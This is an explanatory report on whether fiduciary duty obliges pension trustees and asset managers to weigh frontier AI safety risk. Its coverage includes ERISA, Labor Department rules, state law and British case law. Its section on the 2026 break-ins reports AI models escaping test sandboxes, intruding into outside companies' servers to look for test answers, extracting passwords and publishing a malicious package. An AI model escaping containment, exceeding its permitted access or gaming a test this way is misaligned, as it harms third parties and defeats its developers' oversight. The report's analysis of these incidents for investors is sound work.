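# Whether fiduciary duty requires investors to account for AI safety risk

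## What investors owe, and how AI safety risk reaches them

A person or firm that looks after someone else's property has a legal obligation, called fiduciary duty, to act for that person's benefit. This duty binds the trustees who run pension schemes and the asset managers who invest for them. Some of that pension money now reaches frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The company warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). What a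 trustee may or must do about such a warning is primarily a legal question and only secondarily a financial one.

### The chain from saver to company

A teacher who pays part of her salary into a pension scheme is one of its beneficiaries. A board of trustees controls the money, which is invested to pay members' pensions, and owes its duties to those members. Trustees rarely pick shares themselves. They hire an asset manager, who owes duties to the fund as a client and must follow the written terms of the appointment, but they remain responsible for choosing the manager sensibly and checking the work. The manager buys shares in a company, whose directors owe their duties to the company and, broadly, to its shareholders as a body, but not to the teacher as a saver. She therefore depends on a trustee or the manager to notice if the company takes a reckless risk.

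Loyalty requires a fiduciary to act in the beneficiaries' interest, not for himself, a third party or a cause. A trustee who lends the scheme's money at a below-market rate to his brother's building firm breaks this duty, even if the firm repays the loan in full. Prudence requires a fiduciary to investigate, decide and monitor with the care of a competent investor. Courts judge prudence by the fiduciary's process, not by how the investment turned out, so a trustee who buys an office block without a survey has been careless even if the building doubles in value.

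Much of the argument about AI also depends on the distinction between financial factors and non-financial aims. A financial factor is anything a fiduciary can reasonably expect to affect an investment's risk or return, whatever its subject. A restaurant chain's hygiene record is one, because an outbreak of food poisoning can close restaurants. A non-financial aim is a goal the investor pursues for reasons other than the beneficiaries' risk and return. Trustees who refuse to own a brewery because they disapprove of drinking are pursuing such an aim. If they refused because they expected a new alcohol tax to cut the brewery's profits, they would be acting on a financial factor. The label ESG (environmental, social and governance) covers both kinds of consideration, so calling something an ESG issue doesn't show which kind it is.

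### May, must and must not

Whether fiduciary duty covers AI safety involves three separate questions. Whether an investor may weigh the risk depends mainly on whether it is a financial factor. Whether an investor must weigh it depends on what a competent investor in the same position would have looked into. The duty of loyalty determines when an investor must not, because trustees who accept a worse return for their members in order to slow the development of AI are spending the members' money on a cause, even if it is a good one. The same fund might therefore be free to weigh the risk, obliged to ask about it, and barred from accepting lower returns for its members to make the world safer. Statutes set these limits differently in different countries.

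Angelo Calvello, a consultant and a trustee of the Woodridge Police Pension Fund, argues in a column for Institutional Investor that fiduciary duty requires investors to account for AI safety risk. He says trustees already demand audited accounts from borrowers and stress tests from managers who trade by computer model, but almost none ask the equivalent questions of an AI developer. In his view, failing to ask about a material, foreseeable and unexamined risk may be a breach. This is opinion, not law. The argument is weak where Calvello says that investors need not settle how likely or how severe the danger is, because whether a risk is material depends on the combination of the two. The argument supports a modest duty to ask questions better than a duty to sell, since asking takes little effort and a plausible risk is reason enough to do it.

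Financial and non-financial reasons for investor action are easily mixed, as a campaign on a different subject shows. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* urges pension funds to draw red lines against military uses of AI, citing both the threat of litigation and members' values. A trustee could treat the litigation threat as a financial factor, but members' dislike of war is a non-financial concern, and many laws give trustees much less room to act on it.

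### What counts as AI safety risk

AI safety risk here means the chance that an advanced AI system causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Misuse includes a criminal using a model to shut down a hospital's network. Loss of control means a system does something its developers did not authorise, and they fail to notice or cannot stop it.

Most investor policies on AI cover "responsible AI" rather than AI safety. Calvello observes that the investment industry uses "responsible AI" to mean concerns about bias, explainability, privacy, accountability and job losses, and that bodies such as the CFA Institute, a professional association for investment analysts, class these as governance risks. These risks arise from products already in use and depend on whether a company uses them fairly and legally. AI safety is about whether a system will do what its makers intend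 under stress, under attack or as its abilities grow. The two overlap, since a model that breaks into a company and copies its customer records also causes a privacy breach. But the distinction matters to investors because a system out of control can harm companies that never dealt with its developer, whereas a biased hiring tool harms the people it screens and the firm that used it.

The risk that AI companies are overpriced is also separate from AI safety risk. If AI shares slumped because customers would not pay enough for the product, pension funds would lose a great deal of money even if no AI system had harmed anyone.

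### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of an internal research model escaped their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in a server that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through the server and used it as a message board to share what they found. On 9 July one copy took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the following days the copies ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

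That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment had a live connection that neither firm knew about. One model extracted passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

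Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had found a new vulnerability and used it to escape. Anthropic is a competitor judging its own conduct, though the facts of the cases do differ. An investor might care more about the delay in discovery. Anthropic found out about an April intrusion in late July, and the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so no shareholder could have learned of it from the outside.

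### From incident to loss

An injured company or a government can sue an AI developer. Prosecutors from eight American states sued OpenAI in autumn 2026 for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. A claimant has a stronger case if the developer had warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Any liability that insurance does not cover comes out of shareholders' capital, and Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer at Adelaide University, writes in CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) that insurers may be unable to cover the potential liability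 of AI developers.

A developer may also have to halt a model. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model at fault and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. The quarantine cost no sales because OpenAI never meant to release that model. But delaying the next product could be expensive for a company with large fixed costs. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, and the company would presumably still have to pay much of that while a finished model was on hold.

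New rules could impose the same delay on every developer at once. Khomyn calls for compulsory independent testing before release and clear liability when autonomous systems cause harm. Calvello notes that over 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories have signed a petition asking the United States to control the pace at which AI research is automated. Governments can also act against a single company. Earlier in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could shut it out of government contracts. The designation arose from a policy dispute rather than an accident, so it is evidence of how quickly a government can impose such a measure, but not of what would prompt it to.

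There is little evidence that customers leave after a safety failure. Consumers can react quickly to a controversy: the Business and Human Rights Centre reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app by American users rose by 295% after OpenAI's partnership with the military. No similar reaction is visible after the break-ins. According to Gulf News, Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its incidents, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nobody can say what revenue would have been without the incidents, but a trustee who assumed that customers would leave in large numbers would have been wrong.

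Finally, an incident can damage other companies. Intruders got into Hugging Face's production systems, and the malicious package that ran on 15 machines let a Claude model steal a security firm's credentials. Such harm matters to an investor who owns only the developer if the victim sues or a regulator acts. A diversified investor, which owns shares in most of the market, may also own shares in the victim, and would then bear part of the loss whether or not anyone goes to court.

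### How pension money reaches developers

Before an AI developer lists its shares, pension schemes usually invest in it through a private fund. The scheme supplies money as a limited partner. A venture capital or private equity firm acts as the general partner, which picks the investments and usually contributes less than 5% of the capital. The limited partner learns only what the general partner chooses to share. The Business and Human Rights Centre linked 182 pension funds to 32 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but its count does not show how much they invested. S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026) valued the venture holdings of the ten largest American pension investors in venture capital at $30.37 billion in January 2026, but the share held in AI developers is unknown.

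Some pension funds have invested in Anthropic directly. Goldman Sachs (2025) listed Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors in a September 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, roughly a tenth of the company's value at the close of its first trading day. Swedbank's pension funds bought about €6.26 million of shares in the public offering, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026).

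Far more money reaches AI developers through large listed companies. SpaceX owns xAI, and Alphabet's Google builds its own frontier models. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing, and several of them supply the industry with chips or computing. A fund that holds Google therefore depends on Anthropic in two ways, through Google's Anthropic shares and through Anthropic's ability to pay for the computing it has ordered.

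Index funds buy every share in a published list, so their investors don't decide whether to own a particular company. New York City's pension funds track the Russell 3000 index, and a spokesperson for the city's comptroller said that they would "automatically become long-term investors" once the index included Anthropic. The comptroller, Mark Levine, had just written to Anthropic asking it to postpone the listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimates that index trackers will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026.

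Bondholders are exposed too. Khomyn reports that AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time she wrote, more than four times the previous year's pace. She also reports that nearly half of the year's $80 billion in data-centre bonds carried speculative ratings, meaning that agencies see a substantial risk of default. Lenders also finance chips and take them as security. If an incident idled a developer's models, the borrower's income and the resale value of the chips could fall together. In *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, Benham and MacLellan, two consultants at Meketa Investment Group, extend the concern to private credit, property and infrastructure. They note that most public pension plans that have examined their AI exposure looked only at listed shares.

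### How much is at stake

Published figures for "AI exposure" vary widely because they measure different things. The most detailed come from the Equable Institute, an American think tank on pensions. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* gives Equable's results by fund, and *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*, a Reuters analysis published by CNA, gives the totals. *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, by Equable's Randazzo, describes the Los Angeles County pension fund's review of its own holdings.

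| Investor | What the figure counts | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City pension funds, before the listing | Anthropic only | About $7 million of $330 billion | Daily Sabah |
| New York City pension funds, June 2026 | Equable's basket of listed AI-related companies | $42.5 billion, or 14.8% of assets | Chief Investment Officer |
| Large American public pension funds, June 2026 | 52 listed AI-related companies | 9–11% of assets; 38.5% of listed shares | CNA |
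| Los Angeles County fund, 2026 | AI services, infrastructure and other categories, listed and private | 8–19% of $94 billion | Randazzo |
| Any S&P 500 index fund, 2026 | Share of the index that depends on AI | About 44% | Khomyn |

New York's two figures differ by a factor of about 6,000. Equable did not define "AI-related", and its basket includes Apple and Tesla; seven very large technology companies make up 63.3% of the total. The same basket made up 20.7% of these funds' listed shares at the start of 2010, long before the current boom. So although the larger percentages are a reasonable guide to how a slump in technology shares would affect a pension fund, they are a poor measure of its exposure to the safety practices of Anthropic or OpenAI. They also leave out private equity and debt, which include some of the closest links to developers.

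Chief Investment Officer attributes AI holdings of $578–707 billion to the 25 largest public funds, a widely quoted figure that needs correcting. That range is 9–11% of about $6.4 trillion, which looks like the combined assets of all American state and local plans. Randazzo puts the 25 largest at about two-thirds of that total, so their AI holdings are more likely $390–480 billion.

### An example fund

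Real portfolios are too complicated for simple arithmetic, so the worked examples in later sections use an invented pension fund. It has $100 billion, with $2 billion (2%) in one listed frontier AI developer and the other $98 billion in everything else. The 2% is a round number and is large compared with New York's holding in Anthropic before the listing, which was about 0.002%.

If an incident cuts the developer's value by a fraction *d* and the value of everything else by a fraction *m*, the fund loses 2*d* + 98*m* billion dollars. If the developer's shares halve and nothing else moves, the fund loses $1 billion, or 1% of its assets, which is within the range of an ordinary bad week. A fall of just over 1% across the rest of the portfolio would cost the fund another $1 billion. The two losses are unlikely to be independent, because the other $98 billion includes the developer's suppliers,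 its lenders and any company that its models might break into.

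## Which rules bind an investor in the United States

The law that binds an American investor depends on whose money is being invested. A federal statute governs a company's pension plan, state legislation governs a public pension fund for teachers or police, and state trust law governs a family trust. A manager who invests for any of them must also obey federal securities law and the manager's contract with the client.

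To test all of these rules, suppose the example fund has 2% of its assets in the AI developer, matching the developer's share of the market, and the board cuts this to 1%, moving $1 billion into the fund's other holdings. Investors call this underweighting. The board may expect safety failures to cost shareholders more than the share price allows for, which is a financial reason. Or it may think the developer endangers the public and not want to fund it, which is an ethical reason. Under most American rules, the board's reason determines whether the trade is lawful.

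### Company pension plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private-sector pension plans, including 401(k) plans, in which each employee has an individual account and chooses from a menu of funds that the employer or its committee has picked. Section 404(a)(1) requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest" of the plan's members and other beneficiaries. The fiduciary's "exclusive purpose" must be to pay their benefits and meet the reasonable costs of running the plan. The standard of prudence is that of "a prudent man acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", as quoted in T. Rowe Price's *Fiduciary Insights*. The fiduciary must also diversify to minimise the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to, and must follow the plan's documents where they are consistent with the Act.

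The words "familiar with such matters" set an expert's standard. A board that knows nothing about AI can't use its ignorance as a defence, and would have to learn or hire someone who knows. The Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that "benefits" means financial benefits, so a lower chance of an AI disaster is not itself a benefit under the plan.

ERISA therefore lets the board underweight the developer for the financial reason if it has investigated properly. Doing so for the ethical reason fails the loyalty test, even if the shares later collapse and the trade leaves members better off. The duty to diversify doesn't prevent the trade, since a fund with 1% in one company is at least as well diversified as a fund with 2%.

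### The Labor Department's changing position

The Department of Labor writes regulations under ERISA and enforces them. It has changed its treatment of social and environmental considerations several times.

| Year | Considerations that affect risk or return | Other considerations, when two investments are financially equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No separate treatment | May decide the choice |
| 2015 | Belong in the ordinary financial analysis | May decide the choice |
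| 2020 | Count if "pecuniary" | May decide the choice, if the fiduciary documents why finance could not |
| 2022 | Count; the text gives climate change and other ESG factors as examples | May decide the choice |
| November 2026 (proposal) | Count; the text gives no ESG examples | May never decide the choice |

As Mondaq's *The Department Of Labor's ESG Proposed Rule* recounts, the Department's guidance never allowed fiduciaries to accept lower expected returns or greater risk for the sake of a policy goal, and the 2022 rule kept that ban. A board that underweighted the developer for the public good, expecting to lose money by doing so, would have breached its duty under any of the Department's guidance or rules.

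The most useful change for AI safety came in 2015, when the Department of Labor accepted that an ESG issue could be a material business risk and said that a prudent fiduciary should consider such an issue along with other economic factors. This wording goes further than saying that a fiduciary may consider it. A developer whose models break into other companies' servers has a business risk of this kind, whether or not investors classify it as an ESG issue. In 2018 the Department warned fiduciaries against treating ESG factors as economically relevant too readily, but it did not withdraw the 2015 principle.

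The first Trump administration's 2020 rule defined a pecuniary factor as one that a fiduciary prudently expects to have a material effect on risk or return over a suitable period. It also barred plans from using a fund with non-pecuniary goals as the default for employees who don't choose a fund. The Biden administration declined to enforce the rule and replaced it in November 2022. Congress voted to overturn the replacement in 2023, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, but President Biden vetoed the measure, according to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026). FindLaw has carried a copy of the regulation with the 2020 wording, so readers may want to check the date of any copy they use.

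### The proposal of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the Department proposed to revise the rule again, in "Loyalty and the Exclusive Purpose Rule in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights". The proposal appeared in the Federal Register the next day as document 2026-23936.

The proposal mainly changes the standard of loyalty. The 2022 rule forbids fiduciaries to subordinate members' financial interests to other objectives, which leaves room for a second aim that costs members nothing. The proposal would remove that room by requiring fiduciaries to act "with the exclusive purpose of maximizing" members' interests in their retirement income or financial benefits, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) describes the new duty as pursuing whatever course best advances members' financial interests, adjusted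 for risk.

Maximising in this sense still allows a fiduciary to accept a lower expected return, because the Department says fiduciaries need not chase returns at the expense of prudence, diversification, liquidity or the plan's funding needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the board expects the developer's shares to return 12% in a year without a serious incident and to lose 50% in a year with one, while the rest of the portfolio returns 8%. If *p* is the chance of an incident, the shares' expected return is 0.12(1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*, or 0.12 − 0.62*p*. Once *p* exceeds about 6.5%, that falls below 8% and the underweight raises the portfolio's expected return. If the board puts *p* at 2%, moving $1 billion out of the shares costs members an expected $28 million a year. The board could still defend giving up that return to reduce the portfolio's risk, but it could not count the harm an incident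 would do to people outside the plan as a further reason.

K&L Gates warns that the word "maximizing" could change how fiduciaries must select and monitor every investment, not only those involving ESG. A member might argue, for example, that a committee breached its duty by choosing a good fund when a slightly better one was available. It is unclear how far a court would accept that argument.

The proposal would also abolish the tiebreaker, which had survived even the 2020 rule. Suppose a committee finds two share funds equally good for members, and one of them excludes developers with poor safety records. The 2022 rule allows the committee to choose that fund because it hopes to make AI safer, whereas the proposal would require a financial ground, such as a lower fee. Townhall's *Your Retirement Savings Aren't a Political Slush Fund* (2026), an opinion column in favour of the proposal,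 argues that no two investments are ever identical, so a supposed tie is only a cover for politics. Although investments always differ in some respect, nobody can forecast returns precisely, and a committee will often be unable to say which of two sound funds will do better. Losing the tiebreaker matters less for AI safety than it might seem, because if two funds are level on everything else, even a small expected loss from safety failures is a financial reason to prefer the fund with less exposure.

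The proposal would also remove the provision on participant preferences. The 2022 rule lets a 401(k) committee consider what employees want when it builds a menu of otherwise prudent funds. If half the workforce asked for a fund without frontier AI developers, the committee could count that request in the fund's favour. Under the proposal, the committee could still hear the request, but it would have to justify any action as prudent and loyal without relying on the employees' views. A defender of the 2022 provision could argue that people save more when they like the funds offered, which would be a financial benefit. A committee that relied on this argument would need evidence that its own employees behave that way.

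The Department would also delete the sentence saying that risk and return factors may include climate change and other ESG factors, because it thinks readers may take it to mean that such factors usually affect returns. The deletion makes little difference to AI safety, which the sentence never mentioned. Fiduciaries could still use any factor they reasonably judge relevant to risk and return. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, therefore overstates the proposal when she writes that it would prohibit plans from taking ESG factors into account. Still, officials expect the proposal to have a chilling effect. Almazora reports that one told reporters fiduciaries would "very rarely" find an ESG or impact fund appropriate. The shareholder-advocacy group As You Sow opposes the proposal in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026), while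 the Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, welcomed it as neutral.

Few 401(k) plans would have to change their menus. About 5% offered an ESG fund in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. Townhall's columnist considers voting and engagement (discussions between shareholders and company managers) more important, and the proposal would apply the "maximizing" standard to both. It would also restore a 2020 statement that fiduciaries need not vote on every resolution, and have them consider the cost of acting. If the board kept its full $2 billion stake and pressed the developer to accept independent testing, it would need to expect a gain for the plan. Cutting the chance of a 50% fall by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 million to the board's plan, far more than the cost of a few meetings, but only $100 to a plan with $200,000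 in the shares. Shareholder activism can already create liability. Chambers' *Court Finds American Airlines Liable for Breach of Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* explains that a federal court found a breach of loyalty in *Spence v. American Airlines* even though the plan's process was prudent.

The Department is taking comments on the proposed rule until 25 January 2027, and the 2022 rule remains in effect until a final rule replaces it. Ogletree Deakins' *DOL Plans To Replace ESG Rule For Retirement Plan Fiduciaries* (2025) reported that the Department would stop applying the 2022 rule, but plan members can still sue fiduciaries under ERISA. The new rule would apply only to future conduct, but fiduciaries would have to check existing holdings against it as part of their normal monitoring.

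### A separate safe harbour for 401(k) menus

In March 2026 the Department of Labor published a different proposal, about prudence rather than loyalty. *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) would offer committees that choose 401(k) funds a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects those who follow them. The proposal implements an executive order meant to open these plans to private equity and other alternative assets, but it covers every kind of fund.

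National Law Review's *Back to the Future* lists six factors that a committee would have to consider: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, a benchmark for comparison, and complexity. If the committee considered them thoroughly, a court would presume that its choice was prudent and give its judgment "significant deference". A plaintiff could still rebut the presumption, so critics doubt that the presumption amounts to a safe harbour.

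AI safety risk is not among the six factors. Manifest's *From Prudence and Loyalty to Maximum Discretion*, a critique of the proposal, argues that the list leaves out systemic risks altogether, so a committee may consider them but gets no protection for doing so. That seems a little too pessimistic. Suppose a committee is considering a retirement fund that includes private shares in an AI developer. Performance covers expected losses as well as gains, so it includes the cost of a safety failure. If a serious incident occurred, the manager would have to reprice shares that have no public market, which is a question of valuation. Complexity could cover whether the manager understands the developer's safety practices well enough to explain them. But the proposal would not require an inquiry into AI safety. A committee could work through all six factors without mentioning it and might still obtain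 the presumption.

It also has a narrow scope. Mondaq's *US Department Of Labor Issues Groundbreaking Proposed Rule On Prudence Considerations*, a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the safe harbour covers the selection of funds for a menu but not the later duty to monitor them. A committee that chose well in March could not use it to defend ignoring a string of safety incidents in July. The rule also would not help the example fund's board if the fund promises members a set pension, because it applies only to plans with individual accounts.

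The Department does not appear to have finalised the safe harbour. October Three's *DOL 2026 ERISA agenda* describes a July 2026 list of planned regulations that included it, and Almazora wrote in late November that work on alternative assets was still under way. The two proposals may also conflict. Mondaq's *Robbie Mashburn Discusses 401(k) Investment Rules In The Wall Street Journal* notes that many private funds pursue social goals alongside financial returns. A venture fund that promised both high returns and safer AI would have to persuade a 401(k) committee on returns alone.

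### How much weight courts give the Department

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has validly given the agency.

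Twenty-six states and three private plaintiffs challenged the 2022 rule, and a federal district court in Texas upheld it in September 2023, relying in part on the Department's interpretation. The appeals court sent the case back in July 2024 for reconsideration in light of *Loper Bright*. In February 2025 the district court upheld the rule again, this time without deferring to the Department. It found a tiebreaker compatible with ERISA because a fiduciary who uses one has already concluded that the options serve members equally well.

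That ruling conflicts with the new proposal's premise that the duty of loyalty leaves no room for a tiebreaker. The Department disputes the ruling and has asked for comments on it. A court that agreed with the Texas judge could still uphold the proposal as a valid use of the Department's rulemaking power, but it would not have to accept the claim that ERISA itself demands the change. The Department also weakened that claim by accepting tiebreakers for more than thirty years. The statute's wording and a long, consistent history both support the Department's ban on sacrificing returns, so a trustee deciding about AI safety can rely on that ban with much more confidence than on anything the Department has said about ties.

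Congress could settle the matter by amending ERISA. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act, which would write the 2020 rule's pecuniary test into the statute. The bill is milder than the Department's proposal because it would keep a tiebreaker for fiduciaries who document their reasons. It would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It would not change the result in the test case, because a well-founded expectation of losses from safety failures is a pecuniary factor.

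### Private trusts and the trustee's motive

Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law for private trusts. The Act requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, given the trust's purposes and circumstances. Courts must judge each investment decision as part of the whole portfolio and on the facts at the time the trustee made it. Section 5 requires the trustee to invest solely in the interest of the beneficiaries. According to the official comment, social investing breaches this duty if it sacrifices their interests, for instance by accepting below-market returns.

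Most of these rules are defaults that the person setting up a trust can change. Someone worried about AI could forbid the trustee to invest in any frontier developer, and the trustee would then be right to avoid those companies for a purely ethical reason. Delaware law goes further and lets trustees consider the beneficiaries' personal values. ERISA allows no comparable freedom because a plan's documents cannot override the statute.

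The best-known account of how these duties apply to ESG is *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), by the law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff. They distinguish ESG investing that aims to improve risk and return from ESG investing that aims at a collateral benefit, either to third parties or to the trustee's own conscience. The first kind is lawful if the trustee reasonably concludes that it will benefit the beneficiaries directly by improving risk-adjusted returns, and if obtaining that benefit is the trustee's only motive. Investing for a collateral benefit breaches the duty of loyalty unless the terms of the trust or the beneficiaries have authorised it.

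The condition about motive is strict. Suppose the example fund's board records in its minutes that cutting the stake "protects our members and also slows a dangerous race". On Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's reading, this mixed motive makes the trade disloyal, even if the financial case alone would have justified it. The problem could arise often, because many people who know enough about AI safety to see a financial risk will also care about it as citizens.

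John Langbein, who drafted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, had already criticised such strictness in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). He argued that a trustee who prudently serves the beneficiaries' best interest should have a defence even if someone else also gains. Defenders of the strict rule reply that trustees control the evidence of their own motives, and that courts can rarely tell a sincere financial case from one constructed afterwards. Both arguments have merit, but the strict reading is safer for a trustee to follow because it is closer to the words "solely" and "exclusive". Under that reading, trustees may hold opinions about AI, but the financial case must be the actual reason for their decision.

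### State and city pension funds

ERISA does not apply to government plans, so state constitutions and statutes govern the pension funds of teachers, police officers and city workers. Many of these laws use language taken from ERISA. California's constitution, for example, has the same exclusive-purpose and prudent-person standards, and adds that a retirement board's duty to members takes precedence over any other duty. Under rules like these, the test case has the same result as under ERISA.

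Some scholars think public funds should not be subject to beneficiary primacy, the principle that members' interests come first. A typical public plan promises a fixed pension, so taxpayers make up most of the shortfall when investments do badly. Running the fund entirely for members seems odd when they bear little of the risk. Paul Rose's *Public Wealth Maximization* (2018) proposes that public funds focus on the wealth of the public that backs them. David Webber's *The Use and Abuse of Labor's Capital* (2014) argues instead that trustees should be free to weigh members' wider economic interests, including their jobs. Rose's approach would help a board worried about AI safety, because the board could count costs to the public. For example, if a model shut down the state's hospitals, residents would pay for the damage.

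Rose's argument faces good objections. Members do bear some risk. Detroit, for example, cut the pensions of its general retirees by 4.5% in its bankruptcy. A board that answers to both members and the public can also justify almost any decision by citing one or the other. If it could avoid an AI developer for the public's sake, it could equally prop up a failing local employer. And the public's most direct interest in a pension fund is that it earns enough to keep contributions down, so serving the public would usually still mean maximising returns. Rose's argument makes a reasonable case for state legislatures to change the law, but it gives little protection to a trustee whose statute already contains the word "exclusive".

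Several state legislatures have restricted the use of nonfinancial factors in investing. Florida's 2023 law requires managers of public pension money to decide solely on pecuniary factors, which it says do not include furthering social, political or ideological interests. A Florida board could still underweight an AI developer because it expected lawsuits and product delays, but it would be unwise to describe the decision as a stand for responsible technology.

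Texas in 2021 and Oklahoma in 2022 instead told state funds to cut ties with financial firms that boycott energy companies. These laws do not concern AI developers, but a challenge to Oklahoma's shows that the duty of loyalty can restrain a legislature that dislikes ESG as well as a trustee who favours it. A retired public employee sued, arguing that the law put a political goal ahead of pensioners, and a state judge blocked it in 2024.

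State law may also affect private plans indirectly. ERISA normally overrides state laws that relate to those plans, but National Law Review's *New DOL Guidance Raises Legal Risk of ESG Investments* reports that in April 2026 the Department of Labor made an exception for state laws that require voting advisers to disclose any recommendation made for non-financial reasons.

### Asset managers and their mandates

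An asset manager who gives investment advice for a fee generally falls under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Supreme Court recognised a fiduciary duty under the Act in 1963, although the Act does not state one explicitly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act, interpreted the duty in 2019 to mean that an adviser owes duties of care and loyalty, must serve the client's best interest, and may not put its own interest first. The client can shape these duties by contract, with full disclosure and informed consent, but cannot waive them altogether. A manager with discretion over the assets of an ERISA plan is usually also a fiduciary under ERISA and must meet its stricter standard.

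The mandate, the written terms of the manager's appointment, often settles the test case regardless of motive. If the example fund hires a manager to track an index in which the developer has a 2% weight, the manager can't hold 1% because it fears a safety failure, however good its analysis. It should raise the concern with the board, which can change the mandate. If the fund hires a manager to pick shares, the manager may underweight the developer for the financial reason, within any limits the contract sets on departing from the index.

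A manager needs the client's authority to act on ethical grounds, and clients differ in what they can authorise. A wealthy individual investing her own money can tell a manager to avoid every frontier AI developer on principle and accept the cost. The trustees of a company pension plan cannot give that instruction, because ERISA forbids them to make the same choice themselves.

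## Which rules bind an investor in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia

A British board that wanted to cut the example fund's stake in the AI developer from 2% to 1% would face a less rigid test of motive than an American one. English judges ask what the trust is for and whether the trustees used their power to invest for that purpose. A pension scheme exists to pay pensions, so a financial reason is still the safest. But the courts have left some room for ethical reasons where the cost to the scheme is small. (The leading cases are English, and Scotland has its own trust law, but the main pensions statutes cover both.)

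### What the British cases allow

In 1982 the National Coal Board and the National Union of Mineworkers had five trustees each on the board of the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme, and the union's five included its president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless it stopped new investment overseas, ran down existing foreign holdings and avoided industries that competed with coal. The Coal Board's trustees sued, and in *Cowan v Scargill* Sir Robert Megarry ruled in their favour. He held that if a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are "normally their best financial interests" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *The Evolution Of Fiduciary Duty For UK Pension Schemes As Institutional Investors*, 2026). Trustees must seek the best return, judged against the risks, and put their own political and moral views aside.

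Lawyers have often summarised *Cowan* as a duty to maximise returns. In *Clarifying fiduciary duties in pension investments*, the solicitors O'Brien and Lewis call this an oversimplification at best, and Megarry's reference to risk supports them. *Cowan* therefore allows a board to underweight the developer if it has a financial reason to do so.

The case is less helpful to a board that hopes to make the world safer. Scargill's side argued that a prosperous coal industry would benefit the scheme's members. Megarry found the link too remote, partly because many beneficiaries were pensioners and widows who no longer depended on the mines. A trustee would have the same difficulty arguing that selling $1 billion of shares would protect members from an AI disaster. Megarry accepted that if all the beneficiaries held strict moral views, for example against alcohol, they might not benefit from money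 made from it, but the members of a large pension scheme will rarely all agree about AI.

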